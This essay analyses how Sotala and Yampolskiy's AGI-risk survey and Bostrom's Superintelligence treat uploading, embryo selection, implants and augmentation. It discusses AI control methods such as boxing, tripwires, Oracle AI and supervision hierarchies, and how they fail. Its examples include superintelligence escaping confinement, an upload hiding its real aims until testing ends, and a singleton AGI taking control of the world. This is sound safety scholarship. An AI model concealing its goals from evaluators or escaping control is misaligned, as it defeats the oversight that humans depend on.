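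This wording comes from the journal version, and the abstract changed a little between versions. *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, the 2012 text, said AGI threatened "major damage on a global scale". The abstract that MIRI published in 2013 called it a possible "catastrophic risk to humanity", and the journal's abstract again referred to serious damage. The draft described the last of the three classes as AGIs that are "inherently safe", while the journal says more exactly that they are safe "due to their internal design". Neither the draft's abstract nor the journal's gives a verdict on enhancement.

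### What would count as a solution

The survey's main condition was that a response must make nearly all AGIs safe or prevent the unsafe ones from doing considerable harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy also wanted a response that would work in both a soft and a hard takeoff, which is difficult because the two are dangerous for different reasons. A soft takeoff leaves more time for corrections, but it may produce many competing AGIs, and the winners may be those least burdened with goals such as respecting human values.

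The survey allowed that several proposals together might meet this standard even if none did alone. Calling uploading insufficient "by itself" is therefore a fairly mild criticism.

Uploading a person does not make anybody's AGI safer. Even an upload used for value learning would only supply evidence about human values. Enhancement could meet the main condition on its own only by enabling people to stop unsafe AGIs.

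In their discussion of integrating AGIs with society, Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that ordinary humans and narrow AIs could not enforce laws against powerful AGIs for long, even after a soft takeoff, so the enforcers would have to be AGIs with the right values. A footnote refers readers to the enhancement section for proposals that would let humans stay competitive, so uploads might be able to do the enforcing. They would still have to find every dangerous project, and thinking faster would not by itself reveal what is running on a computer in another country. They would need something like the global surveillance that the survey discusses under regulation, which would face the same political resistance.

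In a soft takeoff, existing uploads would have time to organise and could probably keep early AGIs under control for a while. A hard takeoff is more difficult to judge, because how hard it is depends on the observer. In their discussion of AGIs that police other AGIs, Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a hard takeoff as one too fast for any outside observer to stop. To an upload running at a hundred times human speed, a week-long takeoff would seem to last nearly two years, though the rest of the world would still move at normal speed. They also warn that even a network of AGIs a hundred times as intelligent as humanity might meet a more sophisticated AGI that could overcome it, a risk uploads would share.

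This protection would end once AGIs outpaced the uploads, unless safe AGIs could take over the role. Suppose somebody could build an unsafe AGI in fifteen years, but a safe design would take twenty. To prevent a catastrophe, the uploads would have to hold off the unsafe AGI for five years, and lasting safety would still depend on the safe design. Enhancement alone fails the standard, but it could determine whether a combination of measures succeeds.

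### How the other proposals fared

Most of the alternatives fail the same standard, including most of those that Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured.

| Proposal | Verdict | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Unreasonable | Requires confidence that AGI is remote or harmless, that work now is useless, or that human extinction would not matter |
| Integrate AGIs with society | Work on safe AGI instead | Needs a soft takeoff and AGIs that already have good values |
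| Regulate research | Supported, with doubts | Arms races, and countries that refuse to cooperate |
| Enhance human capabilities | Uploading may be a useful tool | AGIs would probably outpace uploads |
| Relinquish technology | Not viable | Nobody has permanently given up a comparable technology |
| Confine AGIs | A first line of defence | Fails against superintelligence, and some developers would not use it |
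| Have AGIs police one another | A variant of safe design | Most of the AGIs must already be safe |
| Oracle AI | A stepping stone | Owners can easily let it act freely |
| Value learning | The most reliable long-term approach, if it works | May be impossible to specify or compute |
| Human-like AGI | Some promise, but less safe than good value learning | Small departures from the human design might change its values |
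| Evolve or reward good behaviour | Unworkable | Good behaviour in tests may not last elsewhere |
| AGI Nanny | Some promise | Its goals may be as hard to specify as those of a freer AGI |
| Formal verification | Very important to attempt | May be impossible for something as open-ended as human values |
| Motivational weaknesses | Worth studying, but not enough to rely on | Competition encourages developers to remove them |

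Sotala and Yampolskiy reject a whole family outright in only two of these verdicts. They argue against doing nothing by pointing out that people study asteroid impacts even though the chance of one threatening civilisation in the next hundred years is probably below 0.1 per cent. They thought AGI considerably more likely than that within the same period.

They treat relinquishment even more briefly. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had mentioned that China gave up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and they answer him that Japan fought in the Second World War and China now has a navy. Anthony Berglas, who had proposed destroying existing powerful processors, told them he no longer believed this could prevent AGI.

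The survey's doubts about integration also help explain why someone might want enhancement. It quotes an account of horses in Britain, whose numbers peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924 as the internal combustion engine replaced them. There was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed employed, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Unenhanced people might be in the same position in an economy of AGIs, however well the law protected their property. Enhancement is at least an attempt to change how much people can do, although an upload that fell behind would eventually have the same problem.

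Confinement and Oracle AI appear beside merging in the introduction's list and have similar weaknesses. Sotala and Yampolskiy cautiously recommend confinement software that is cheap and easy to install, since a team that created AGI unexpectedly might have made no other preparations. But a team with this software might think it had already done enough. An Oracle AI might be safe while its owner used it only for answers, but a trading firm would lose money if it waited for a person to approve each decision. Someone close to death might free even a dangerous AGI if there was a small chance it could save them.

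In their conclusion, Sotala and Yampolskiy write that confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses "are not solutions to the problem of AGI risk", because they neither stop other people from building unsafe AGIs nor guarantee that a sufficiently intelligent AGI would be safe. They say nothing that blunt about uploading, where they use the qualifiers "probably" and "by itself". The word "insufficient" therefore doesn't show that they thought less of enhancement than of the other medium-term proposals.

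Even value learning does not clearly meet the condition about nearly all AGIs. If one laboratory builds a machine with excellent values, another can still build one with terrible values. Either the safe machine would have to become powerful enough to restrain the rest, or every developer would have to adopt its design. Some supporters accepted the first option. Yudkowsky had proposed an AGI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. According to the survey's summary of one defence of this idea, one of its desirable features is that there would be only one superintelligent AGI, which would take control of the world. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention this but do not count it as a drawback of value learning, though they worry that a small team of fast uploads might have tremendous power.

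### What the verdict rests on

Sotala and Yampolskiy give only one reason directly for their verdict, that AGIs "seem likely to eventually outpace uploads". They separately raise the doubts that AGI might come first and that evolution might change what uploads value. Those doubts make uploading less likely to help, but the verdict would stand without them.

The claim about outpacing assumes that people keep building more capable AGIs. If uploads ran the world and all agreed to stop, nothing would outpace them. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that present governments could make such an agreement, but did not ask whether uploads would do better. Uploads might coordinate more easily, as Shulman suggested, or compete more fiercely. "Likely" therefore seems fair, and a stronger claim would need an argument about politics as well as about how easily people can modify minds.

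Sotala and Yampolskiy could have made a stronger case for their conclusion without this claim. Even if uploads kept up with AGIs forever, they might fail to stop an unsafe one from doing enormous harm, so keeping up would not be enough to meet the survey's standard.

A more serious problem is that the survey does not estimate how long "eventually" might be. Its verdict would be true whether uploads fell behind after a month or after a century. A month might be useful to a team of very fast uploads but would hardly help anyone else, while a century would probably be the most valuable thing that any proposal in the survey could offer. "Might buy us some time" covers both cases, so readers cannot tell from it how much anyone should spend on uploading instead of on research into safe AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy settle that question on other grounds, by agreeing with those who consider such research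 the primary solution.

### Drugs, genes and implants

The survey's sentence about insufficiency is about uploads. The conclusion's only comment on the other proposals in the family is that enhancement could somewhat reduce the risk.

The verdict extends easily to implants meant to keep people level with AGIs, because if uploads cannot keep up, people who are still partly biological have even less chance. It also extends to memory drugs, which are very unlikely to make a person think a thousand times faster.

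The objection applies less well to the hope that enhancement would help people solve problems, because that hope does not depend on parity with machines. This kind of enhancement could also begin before anyone was able to upload a brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not weigh its benefits against the help it would give to dangerous technologies. They discuss moral enhancement, which might counter that danger, mainly under integration, where they conclude that the work should wait for safe AGI. They base this conclusion on the values of machines and say little about whether changing human motives would help.

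George Annas and his co-authors had argued that genetically engineering people would lead to war between "posthumans" and everyone else, and that inheritable changes should therefore be illegal. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite this argument under relinquishment, as reasoning that someone might also apply to AGI. Oddly, they do not mention it under enhancement, though it is more obviously an objection to that. If they had, the family's problems would have included violence between people as well as competition with machines. They reached a considered verdict on uploading but did not really evaluate the rest of the family.

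### Did the societal label affect the judgement?

Human-like AGI is the best comparison with uploading, because it also relies on a mind that resembles ours but is classed as an internal constraint. Sotala and Yampolskiy make much the same objection to both. A close reproduction of the human mind might be hard to modify, and they expect less human, more efficient designs to outcompete it. Even so, they name human-like AGI as one of the two most promising long-term approaches, but consider uploading at best a medium-term aid.

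An upload looks safer than a human-like AGI in some ways. Sotala and Yampolskiy feared that even a minor departure from the human design might give a human-like AGI unacceptable values, and that avoiding this might require an extensive understanding of the brain. A faithful upload starts with a particular person's values, and its makers may not need to understand how the brain produces them. But it also starts with that person's faults. People have often abused power, and small brain injuries can greatly change how they behave. Sotala and Yampolskiy called this the unsolved "safe *Homo sapiens*" problem and thought engineers might be able to design a human-like AGI without it. But they also expected uploads to be able to edit themselves, so the difference is one of degree.

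The label alone did not determine how the survey ranked a proposal. The five medium-term proposals come from all three classes, and two of them, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses, are internal constraints, as human-like AGI is. But the label probably did determine which comparisons Sotala and Yampolskiy made. They asked whether uploads could compete with AGIs, as one would ask of people, and hardly considered whether an upload might be a safer AGI than one designed by engineers. If they had, they might have ranked uploading nearer to human-like AGI, though still without calling it sufficient.

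## How did Superintelligence treat biological enhancement and brain emulation as paths?

Sotala and Yampolskiy considered enhancement as a defence against AGI. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), first considered it as a possible source of superintelligence. His second chapter discusses how an intellect far beyond ours might come to exist, and later chapters discuss how to make it safe.

Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. This excludes a chess program, which excels in only one domain. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of or whether it is conscious, so an upload, a genetically altered person, or a large population of such people working together could qualify.

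The chapter covers five routes: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, "biological cognition" (improving living brains), brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Biological cognition takes up about eight pages, slightly more than AI.

### Choosing embryos

Bostrom began with cheap and familiar measures. Better nutrition, less lead and fewer parasites all help the brain develop, and iodised salt prevents a common cause of lifelong mental impairment for a few cents per person a year. He thought these measures could raise the abilities of deprived people but would never produce superintelligence. He also doubted that a drug could make a healthy person dramatically more intelligent, because a brain depends on a delicate balance of many factors, especially before birth. (He wrote the book on coffee and nicotine chewing gum.)

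Bostrom expected more from genetics. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors can already test embryos for a disorder such as Huntington's disease and implant one that does not have it. Clinics could select for intelligence in the same way if researchers had enough data on which genetic variants go with it, even without knowing how the variants work.

Suppose a couple has *n* embryos, and the clinic implants the one with the highest genetic score. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

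gain = *m*(*n*) × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores among the couple's embryos. The other factor, *m*(*n*), is the expected largest value in *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two draws it is 1/√π, or about 0.56. If *s* is 7.5 IQ points, the formula reproduces all of Bostrom's figures for a single round of selection.

| Embryos to choose from | *m*(*n*) | Gain if *s* = 7.5 | Figure in the book |
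|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 24.3 | 24.3 |

Returns from embryo selection diminish steeply. Choosing from a hundred embryos gains only about four and a half times as much as choosing from two.

The value of 7.5 comes from a standard genetic model. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. The calculation assumes that half of this variance, 112.5, is due to genetic variants whose effects add up. About half of that 112.5 lies between children of the same parents, which leaves 56.25, and the square root of 56.25 is 7.5. The assumption was reasonable at the time, as *SRG 4*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, cites an estimate that common genetic variation explains about half of the differences in adults' fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar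 problems.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) also puts the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos at 11.5 IQ points. Bostrom co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the book's figure.

All these figures are upper limits, because they assume that the clinic knows every relevant additive variant and that the chosen embryo always becomes a child. IVF at the time usually produced fewer than ten embryos, so selecting the best of a hundred would have required a new source of eggs.

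Bostrom observed that partial knowledge would reduce the gain by less than people might expect. This is because the gain is proportional to the square root of the share of the population's variance that a score explains. If that share is *p*, then *s* is 15 × √(*p*/2). The reading group's post mentions genetic studies that could predict only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in intelligence. At 2 per cent, *s* is 1.5 points and the best of ten embryos gains about 2.3 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a later cost-benefit analysis based on the methods of 2016 and 2017, found that common variants could explain at least a third of the variance, and put the upper limit for the best of ten at 9 points. For a third, the formula gives 9.4 points, so the 2 per cent score explains about a sixteenth as much variance but gives about a quarter of the gain.

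Actual gains would probably be smaller, because genetic scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Among strangers, the scores partly reflect family background, which siblings share.

Gains of this size would hardly matter to the world unless many parents used the technique. Bostrom thought that if only 0.25% of parents did, choosing the best of ten embryos would have negligible effects, and the public controversy would matter more. If 10% did, he expected a large fraction of Harvard undergraduates to be enhanced. According to the abstract of *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, selection alone might have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next fifty years.

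### Ten generations in five years

Selection is much more powerful when repeated over several generations, since each generation combines the chosen genes in new ways. Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add less than 65 IQ points over five generations and less than 130 over ten. Both limits are slightly higher than the single-generation gain of 11.5 points multiplied by the number of generations. At twenty or thirty years per generation, however, ten generations would take two or three centuries.

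Iterated embryo selection would remove most of that wait. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an online reference entry, Carl Shulman first described the technique in its current form in 2009. Researchers would test a batch of embryos, keep the best ones, and turn stem cells from them into sperm and eggs, a step that Bostrom thought might take six months or less. Then they would combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos and repeat the process. Ten rounds would take about five years, with no need to wait for each generation to grow up.

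A laboratory would need to do this only once, because it could use the final cell lines to produce large numbers of embryos. But the children would not have the usual genetic relationship to the parents who raised them, which Bostrom thought would put people off in many cultures.

He estimated that the average person conceived this way might equal or slightly surpass the most intelligent human who has ever lived, and that a large population of such people might be a collective superintelligence. His figure of 100 or more IQ points for the technique roughly fits that claim. If IQ followed a bell curve even at the extremes, the highest IQ among the roughly 100 billion people born so far would be about 6.7 standard deviations, or 100 points, above average.

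This extrapolates far outside the normal range, where no test can measure scores and no one has observed whether the effects of genetic variants keep adding up. Bostrom put the limit on the gain from all additive variants together at between 100 and 300 IQ points, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the estimate was.

The technique also depended on making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which nobody could yet do in humans. Researchers had produced fertile mice this way, but had only made cells resembling human eggs and sperm. One expert Bostrom quotes thought human use might be "10 or even 50 years in the future".

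With still better technology, people might synthesize an embryo's whole genome to order, leaving out the slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries, perhaps hundreds per person. Bostrom compared this to spell-checking a text. Each mutation does very little damage, but together they might account for a significant part of the differences in people's intelligence.

### The wait for children to grow up

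Bostrom did not expect genetic enhancement to affect society significantly before the middle of the century. He allowed five to ten years for researchers to gather the data, ten years for parents to take up the technique, and twenty to twenty-five years for the children to reach productive age. That is 35 to 45 years in total, which would put the effect between 2049 and 2059 if the work had begun when the book came out in 2014.

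More money could shorten the first two periods but not the third. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn twenty in 2047. Changing the genes of living adults would avoid that delay, but the new genes would have to reach a great many brain cells, and the brain would already have developed. Bostrom thought changes to embryos could probably achieve more.

Bostrom expected adoption of embryo selection to start slowly and then speed up. Some countries might ban it, and many couples would prefer to conceive naturally. In a 2004 poll, 28 per cent of Americans approved of selecting embryos for "strength or intelligence", against 68 per cent for avoiding a fatal childhood disease. But opinions can change quickly. The share of Americans who said they would use IVF to treat infertility rose from 18 per cent a few years before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 to 53 per cent shortly afterwards.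 Parents who saw enhanced children taking the places at elite schools would want the same advantage for their own, and governments would worry about falling behind other countries.

Bostrom suggested that some governments might also encourage selection for traits other than intelligence, such as docility, obedience or conformity, among everyone outside the ruling group. Persson and Savulescu hoped to change people's motives by genetic means, but such means could also serve a sinister purpose, making people easier to govern without making them kinder or more careful with dangerous technology.

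### Copying a brain instead of understanding it

Bostrom called whole brain emulation "barefaced plagiarism" because it would copy a brain. He thought, as in the 2008 roadmap, that people could do this without solving the problems an AI programmer has to solve, such as how to make a machine learn, form concepts and deal with uncertainty. They mostly lacked the tools: microscopes fast enough to image a whole brain, software to turn the images into a model, and computers to run it.

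Brain emulation would require less theory with better scans and faster computers, because people could include more detail instead of having to understand the brain well enough to know what to leave out. Bostrom thought the likely level of detail was individual neurons and their connections, with some information about their branches and synapses.

If the brain must be simulated at a much lower level, emulation loses most of its appeal. The post *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who argued that emulation was infeasible because it would have to simulate molecules. On his view, people could avoid needing the theory only with technology they could never build.

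AI researchers might also try to avoid theory by running evolution on a computer until it produced intelligence. Bostrom estimated that repeating the relevant part of natural evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed 3.39 × 10¹⁶. The lower limit seems to be a slip, because he assumed 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years, and his least demanding model of a neuron takes about one operation per second, which gives 10³⁴. Either way, the method was far out of reach, though he thought a search designed to find intelligence could be vastly more efficient than natural selection.

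This difference between theory and equipment made emulation easier to forecast. Bostrom was fairly confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years of his writing, because several of the technologies it required did not exist. He was less sure about AI, because somebody could conceivably, though it was unlikely, have the right insight and write a program on an ordinary personal computer that could go on to improve itself. AI developers have since made much of their progress with larger neural networks and far more computing power, so AI has relied on equipment more than this example suggests.

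He also expected emulation to give more warning. Once researchers had emulated a small animal such as a roundworm, they could work up to a honeybee, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human, mostly by scaling up the same methods. The first step was harder than it looked because biologists, who had known since the mid-1980s how the roundworm's 302 neurons connect, still did not know which connections excite and which inhibit.

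Brain emulation might arrive without this warning if good models of neurons came last. Researchers could then have excellent scans and fast computers and still produce something like a brain in the middle of a seizure. Once they corrected the last error, the emulation might suddenly work. A participant in the reading group compared this to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's store of technology, where better tools bring no visible benefit until the lock opens and everything inside becomes available at once.

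### Why not connect the brain to a computer?

Bostrom was much less hopeful about implants. Supporters wanted implants to give people a computer's perfect memory, fast arithmetic and rapid data transmission. He accepted that researchers could connect brains to computers, but thought few healthy people would have a good reason to want an implant.

Surgery was the most immediate problem. Electrodes can cause infection or bleeding, move out of place, and impair thinking. Bostrom discussed an implant for Parkinson's disease that merely sends a current into one part of the brain. In a demonstration video, a man who cannot move gets up, walks across the room and pirouettes once the current is on. Yet one study found that patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A severely disabled patient may well accept such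 risks, but a healthy person would need a large benefit to justify them.

It is hard to see what people would gain from brain implants, because they already have excellent connections to computers. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to a large area of the brain that evolved to interpret them. For output, Bostrom pointed out that an implant that picked up inner speech would do roughly the same job as a microphone and speech recognition software. A device on a desk is also easier to replace than one in the skull.

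Faster connections to the brain would not help much if it could not use the extra information. A student shown every page of a difficult book in a minute would not understand it any sooner. Bostrom thought people are limited by how fast they make sense of information, which involves almost the whole brain. Improving that substantially would require a "whole brain prosthesis", which he considered another name for AGI, and anyone who could build one would not need to implant it.

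Shulman later doubted implants for much the same reason. The argument also applies to the exocortex that Sotala and Valpola had proposed. Their design would add thinking capacity as well as a faster connection, so it might make someone cleverer. But an artificial cortex that capable would already be a large part of an AGI, and someone could run it without connecting it to a human.

Direct communication between brains is also difficult because they lack the common formats that let computers exchange files. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so the pattern of activity that means "justice" to one person may mean nothing in another's brain. An interface would have to translate between them in real time, reading from and writing to perhaps billions of neurons. Bostrom thought that people who understood the brain well enough to build such an interface could probably use that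 knowledge to build an AI. If the two sides gradually learned to interpret each other, as Sotala and Valpola had hoped, the brains themselves would do much of the translating. This answers the objection about formats better than the one about surgery.

Bostrom did not dismiss implants completely. In one experiment, researchers recorded from a dozen or two electrodes in one part of a rat's hippocampus, which is important for memory, and sent signals to a similar number of neurons in another part. A processor learned to distinguish the activity for "left lever" from the activity for "right lever". The device could restore the memory when the researchers blocked the normal connection, and make it clearer than usual when they did not. This is a real enhancement, but a limited one, since the rat only had to remember which of two levers to press.

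### Several routes to the same place

The last route is a large network of people, none of whom would need to change their brain. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought such a network might become superintelligent as a whole through better communication, incentives that fit the group's aims, and better ways of combining what its members know. The internet was one candidate. One reader argued that a team of people with increasingly good AI has no upper limit, and another answered that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. De Garis had made the same objection to cyborgs, so it evidently applies whether or not the machine is inside someone's head.

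Bostrom gave no numbered ranking, though he placed brain-computer interfaces last. The order of the other paths depends on what one wants from them. He thought emulation and biological enhancement were both likely to succeed eventually, because they needed a lot of gradual progress but no major discovery. AI was harder to predict and might arrive more suddenly. He expected biological methods to produce "at least weak forms of superintelligence", but thought machines had far greater potential, since even the transistors of the time worked on a timescale ten million times shorter than that of neurons.

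The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a short article from 2014, adds a judgment about which route would be best for people. It suggests that the most attractive way to machine superintelligence may be to enhance human biology first. (Bostrom discussed the preferred order of the technologies later in his book.)

He also argued that people are more likely to reach superintelligence if there are several routes to it. Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of producing superintelligence this century, emulation 30 per cent and biology 20 per cent. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), or 72 per cent.

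One reader objected in the discussion of *SRG 4* that there "aren't really many paths, and they are not independent". A long war or a worldwide ban on research might stop all three. If the paths shared enough obstacles, the combined chance of success could be as low as 50 per cent, the chance for AI alone. The objection weakens Bostrom's argument but does not refute it, because an extra path cannot lower the combined chance unless it takes money or people away from the others.

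Progress on one route can also help with another. Work on emulation might lead to AI before it leads to emulation, as Shulman also pointed out, and genetically enhanced scientists might build an AI that nobody today could build. Bostrom asked readers to imagine a world in which the average person was as intelligent as Alan Turing or John von Neumann, and millions were far more intelligent.

### How the chapter differs from the survey

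Sotala and Yampolskiy treat the possibility that enhanced scientists could build an AGI sooner as an objection to enhancement, while Bostrom's chapter treats it as a reason to take machine superintelligence more seriously. Each route is another way for a mind that people cannot control to come into existence, so having more routes is not good news in itself.

The chapter also covers enhancement other than uploading in more detail than the survey does. Bostrom estimated how much genetic selection could raise intelligence and how long it would take. These estimates bear on the survey's hope that smarter people might solve the problem of AGI safety. A gain of ten IQ points might produce more people capable of doing the research, but they could help only if AGI arrived well after the middle of the century or people delayed it.

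Bostrom's doubts about interfaces count most heavily against merging with machines in the narrow sense, which he considered the least promising way to make people much more intelligent. He did not show in this chapter that such a link would be useless for other purposes. Turney wanted one to control an AGI, and a link might conceivably allow that without making the person more intelligent.

The two works judged uploading by different standards. Bostrom distinguished a faithful emulation, which keeps a person's knowledge, skills and values, from a distorted one, which can do most of the same intellectual work but has some significantly non-human dispositions. He thought the first emulations would probably not be faithful. A distorted emulation of a scientist would still count as progress towards superintelligence if it could do the scientist's work. But Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted uploads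 to protect people, so the emulation's makers would also have to know which of the scientist's values it had kept.

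## Did Superintelligence also count enhancement as a way to control AI?

Yes, though in the second chapter Bostrom treated brain emulation and biological enhancement only as paths to superintelligence, he later discussed both as ways to make it safer. In the ninth chapter he listed enhancing a trustworthy mind as one of eight methods of control. In the twelfth he considered how people could adjust an emulation's motives, and in the fourteenth whether they should try to develop emulations or cleverer humans before AI. He was doubtful about promoting emulation and cautiously in favour of making humans cleverer.

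### Starting from a mind with acceptable motives

Bostrom divided methods of control into capability control, which limits what a superintelligence can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) describes the same division in its discussion of the book. The two classes roughly match the survey's external and internal constraints.

| Method | Class | What a project does | Could it work on an upload? |
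|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Capability control | Lets the system affect the world only through an approved channel | Yes |
| Incentives | Capability control | Arranges rewards, penalties or rivals so that the system gains by cooperating | Yes |
| Stunting | Capability control | Limits its intelligence or information, for instance with slow hardware | Yes |
| Tripwires | Capability control | Tests it, perhaps secretly, and shuts it down at signs of danger | Yes |
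| Direct specification | Motivation selection | Writes rules or goals into it | Barely |
| Domesticity | Motivation selection | Gives it goals of very limited scope | Barely |
| Indirect normativity | Motivation selection | Gives it a procedure for working out what to value | Barely |
| Augmentation | Motivation selection | Takes a mind with acceptable motives and makes it more intelligent | Yes |

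The last column applies Bostrom's definitions to uploads. He observed that many of the other ways of selecting motives would not apply if superintelligence first came from something other than AI. An upload's goals are spread through a copied brain, not written down where a programmer could rewrite them.

Augmentation is attractive because it avoids the need to write down human values. A project could choose a scientist known for her honesty, upload her, check that she behaved as before, and then raise her intelligence, all without having to define honesty. Bostrom thought the method could also apply to biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces and organisations, since they all start with ordinary people.

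Augmentation doesn't help with a newly built "seed AI", Bostrom's term for an AI that begins fairly simple and then improves itself. Such a machine has no acceptable motives until somebody supplies them, which is the hard part. One reader, commenting on *Superintelligence 14*, Katja Grace's post on this part of the book for the online reading group, suggested that an engineered AI might still be a better starting point than an upload, because its makers could test it for years and trace where its values came from. But they would first have to give the machine good values, at least at a modest level of intelligence, so augmentation could not replace solving that problem.

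Whether anyone can use augmentation therefore depends largely on the route to superintelligence. Grace drew the same conclusion from the chapter, and added that people might still have some choice over which technology they develop first. Bostrom returned to emulation later in the book because of that choice.

Enhanced people might also support capability control. Koene had hoped that a balance of intelligence would keep everyone safe. Bostrom's incentive methods include such a balance, because an agent among equals has reasons to obey the law. He thought it would probably need either a slow takeoff or careful coordination to stop any project from pulling ahead. Even then, an AI with worthless goals would spend its share of the world's resources on those goals.

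### How the motives might go wrong

Augmentation could fail because greater intelligence might change the motives that made the person a good choice. Human motivation evolved without a clear design, and nobody understands it well. Bostrom pointed out that an imperfect emulation might preserve someone's intellect but lose parts of her personality. Biological enhancement might also alter motives, though perhaps less. An organisation that got better at thinking collectively might become less considerate towards outsiders or some of its own members.

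None of this requires competition, whereas the selection that Hanson and Shulman described does. The project's sponsor would find it hard to get any guarantee about the enhanced mind's final goals.

Several of Grace's readers were more worried than Bostrom. One argued that brain injuries can dramatically change a person's character, and that new abilities might similarly disrupt the processes an upload uses to control herself. But enhancement might be less dangerous than injury, because engineers could test a change on a copy and reverse it. Grace wrote that emulations would probably have human desires "at least at the start", and suggested researching the motives of drastically enhanced emulations.

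Bostrom compared augmentation with an AI whose designers had specified it mathematically. That AI might be much stranger than any human, but people might be able to understand how it worked and even prove some things about its behaviour. The comparison is less favourable to AI now than in 2014, because today's leading systems are large neural networks. Bostrom had already warned that some neural networks are opaque because they store information in ways that need not match human concepts. A project choosing between augmentation and AI today could not fully inspect either kind of mind.

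### Adjusting and supervising an upload

In a short passage on "emulation modulation", Bostrom suggested that people might change an upload's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. A project that thought its upload was too ambitious might test several treatments on copies of her and choose the one that made her more cautious without making her less able. Drugs already change people's motives to a limited extent, and digital treatments should be easier to develop because researchers could reach any part of the emulated brain and run carefully controlled experiments.

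The copies in those experiments might be people. Laws or moral scruples could therefore slow the research, and Bostrom feared that teams might make uploads dangerously intelligent before learning how to test or adjust the uploads' goals, or that less scrupulous teams might take the lead. Yet he thought emulation research might involve fewer moral violations than AI research, because people would recognise the moral claims of a human-like mind more easily than those of an alien one. Programmers already penalise simple learning programs in huge numbers, and he doubted that they would know when to stop.

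He also proposed having uploads supervise one another's enhancement. Suppose a project has 1,000 uploads and a new way to improve their memory. It gives the improvement to twenty of them, and a panel of the others studies the results. If the panel finds that the twenty have become less trustworthy, the project gives them no more enhancements and excludes them from important decisions. Otherwise, the rest receive the improvement too. The project can repeat this many times, and it can leave some of the original uploads unmodified to keep checking the others.

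This improves on trying changes and keeping whatever works, but its safety depends on the tests. People can check a test only on the kinds of minds they already have, and must then apply it to more capable ones. Smaller steps and longer trials would help, though a project in a race might not feel it has time for them. An upload might also hide her real aims until the trial was over.

Bostrom therefore considered permanent supervision, with one supervisor for every two workers, one higher supervisor for every two of those, and so on. Above 1,024 workers there would be 512 supervisors, then 256, and eventually one at the top, for a total of 1,023, so the arrangement would roughly double the computing the project needed. Each supervisor could watch everything her subordinates did, and could pause them, delete them or return them to an earlier state. These large advantages might let her control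 subordinates somewhat more intelligent than herself. A few humans could direct the whole structure.

Bostrom's scheme partly addresses a problem with the survey's plan for a very fast team of uploads, whose human supervisor would have years of work to review every evening. Most of his supervisors could run as fast as the workers. But the scheme would give the humans at the top enormous power, and someone would still have to decide who they should be.

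He admitted that the arrangement sounded like a labour camp. To make it less cruel, he suggested that a project could use only volunteers, give them comfortable surroundings and time to rest, and let them withdraw at any time. It could store those who withdrew and restart them in better conditions once the danger had passed. He was unsure whether the structure would be stable, since a more complicated system can fail in more ways.

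The same chapter mentions a different use for a human mind, proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano. An AI's goal could be whatever a particular person would write down if she had unlimited computing power and as many copies of herself as she needed to think it through. An emulation would be the obvious way to specify that person, but Christiano noticed that a mathematical definition would be enough, even if nobody could run it. The definition might be the simplest model that fits several gigabytes of measurements of her behaviour. Like the survey's suggestion that an AGI could learn values from an upload, this would base the AI's goals on a human mind, but uploading would not have to come before the AI. Bostrom called the idea half-baked, and the AI would still have to work out the output of a model it could not run.

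### Would it be safer to have emulation first?

In chapter 14 Bostrom proposed a principle he called differential technological development. He argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce danger, because the order in which technologies arrive matters even if every feasible one will eventually exist. If emulation is safer than AI, the principle seems to favour work on emulation. Bostrom considered three reasons to think emulation is safer and doubted all of them.

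One was that people would understand uploads better, because they have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do and none of human-level AI. But that experience is with unmodified minds, so it is little help in predicting how a mind would respond to changes intended to make it superintelligent. A careful team might also design an AI whose development was easier to predict than an upload's.

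Bostrom qualified the further argument that uploads would inherit human motives. He replied that capturing those motives might require a very accurate emulation, and that even someone chosen for great virtue might behave differently if she suddenly had a chance to rule the world. He thought an upload would still be more likely to have human-like aims than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, though how reassuring readers found this would depend on their view of human nature.

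The remaining reason was that emulation might lead to a slower takeoff. Emulating a brain uses computing power less efficiently than a well-designed AI would, so there might be less spare hardware for uploads to expand into. Uploads might also improve mainly by becoming faster and more numerous, not by thinking in a fundamentally better way. A slower takeoff would leave more time for corrections, but it would also make competition among several powers more likely afterwards, and Bostrom doubted that this would be good.

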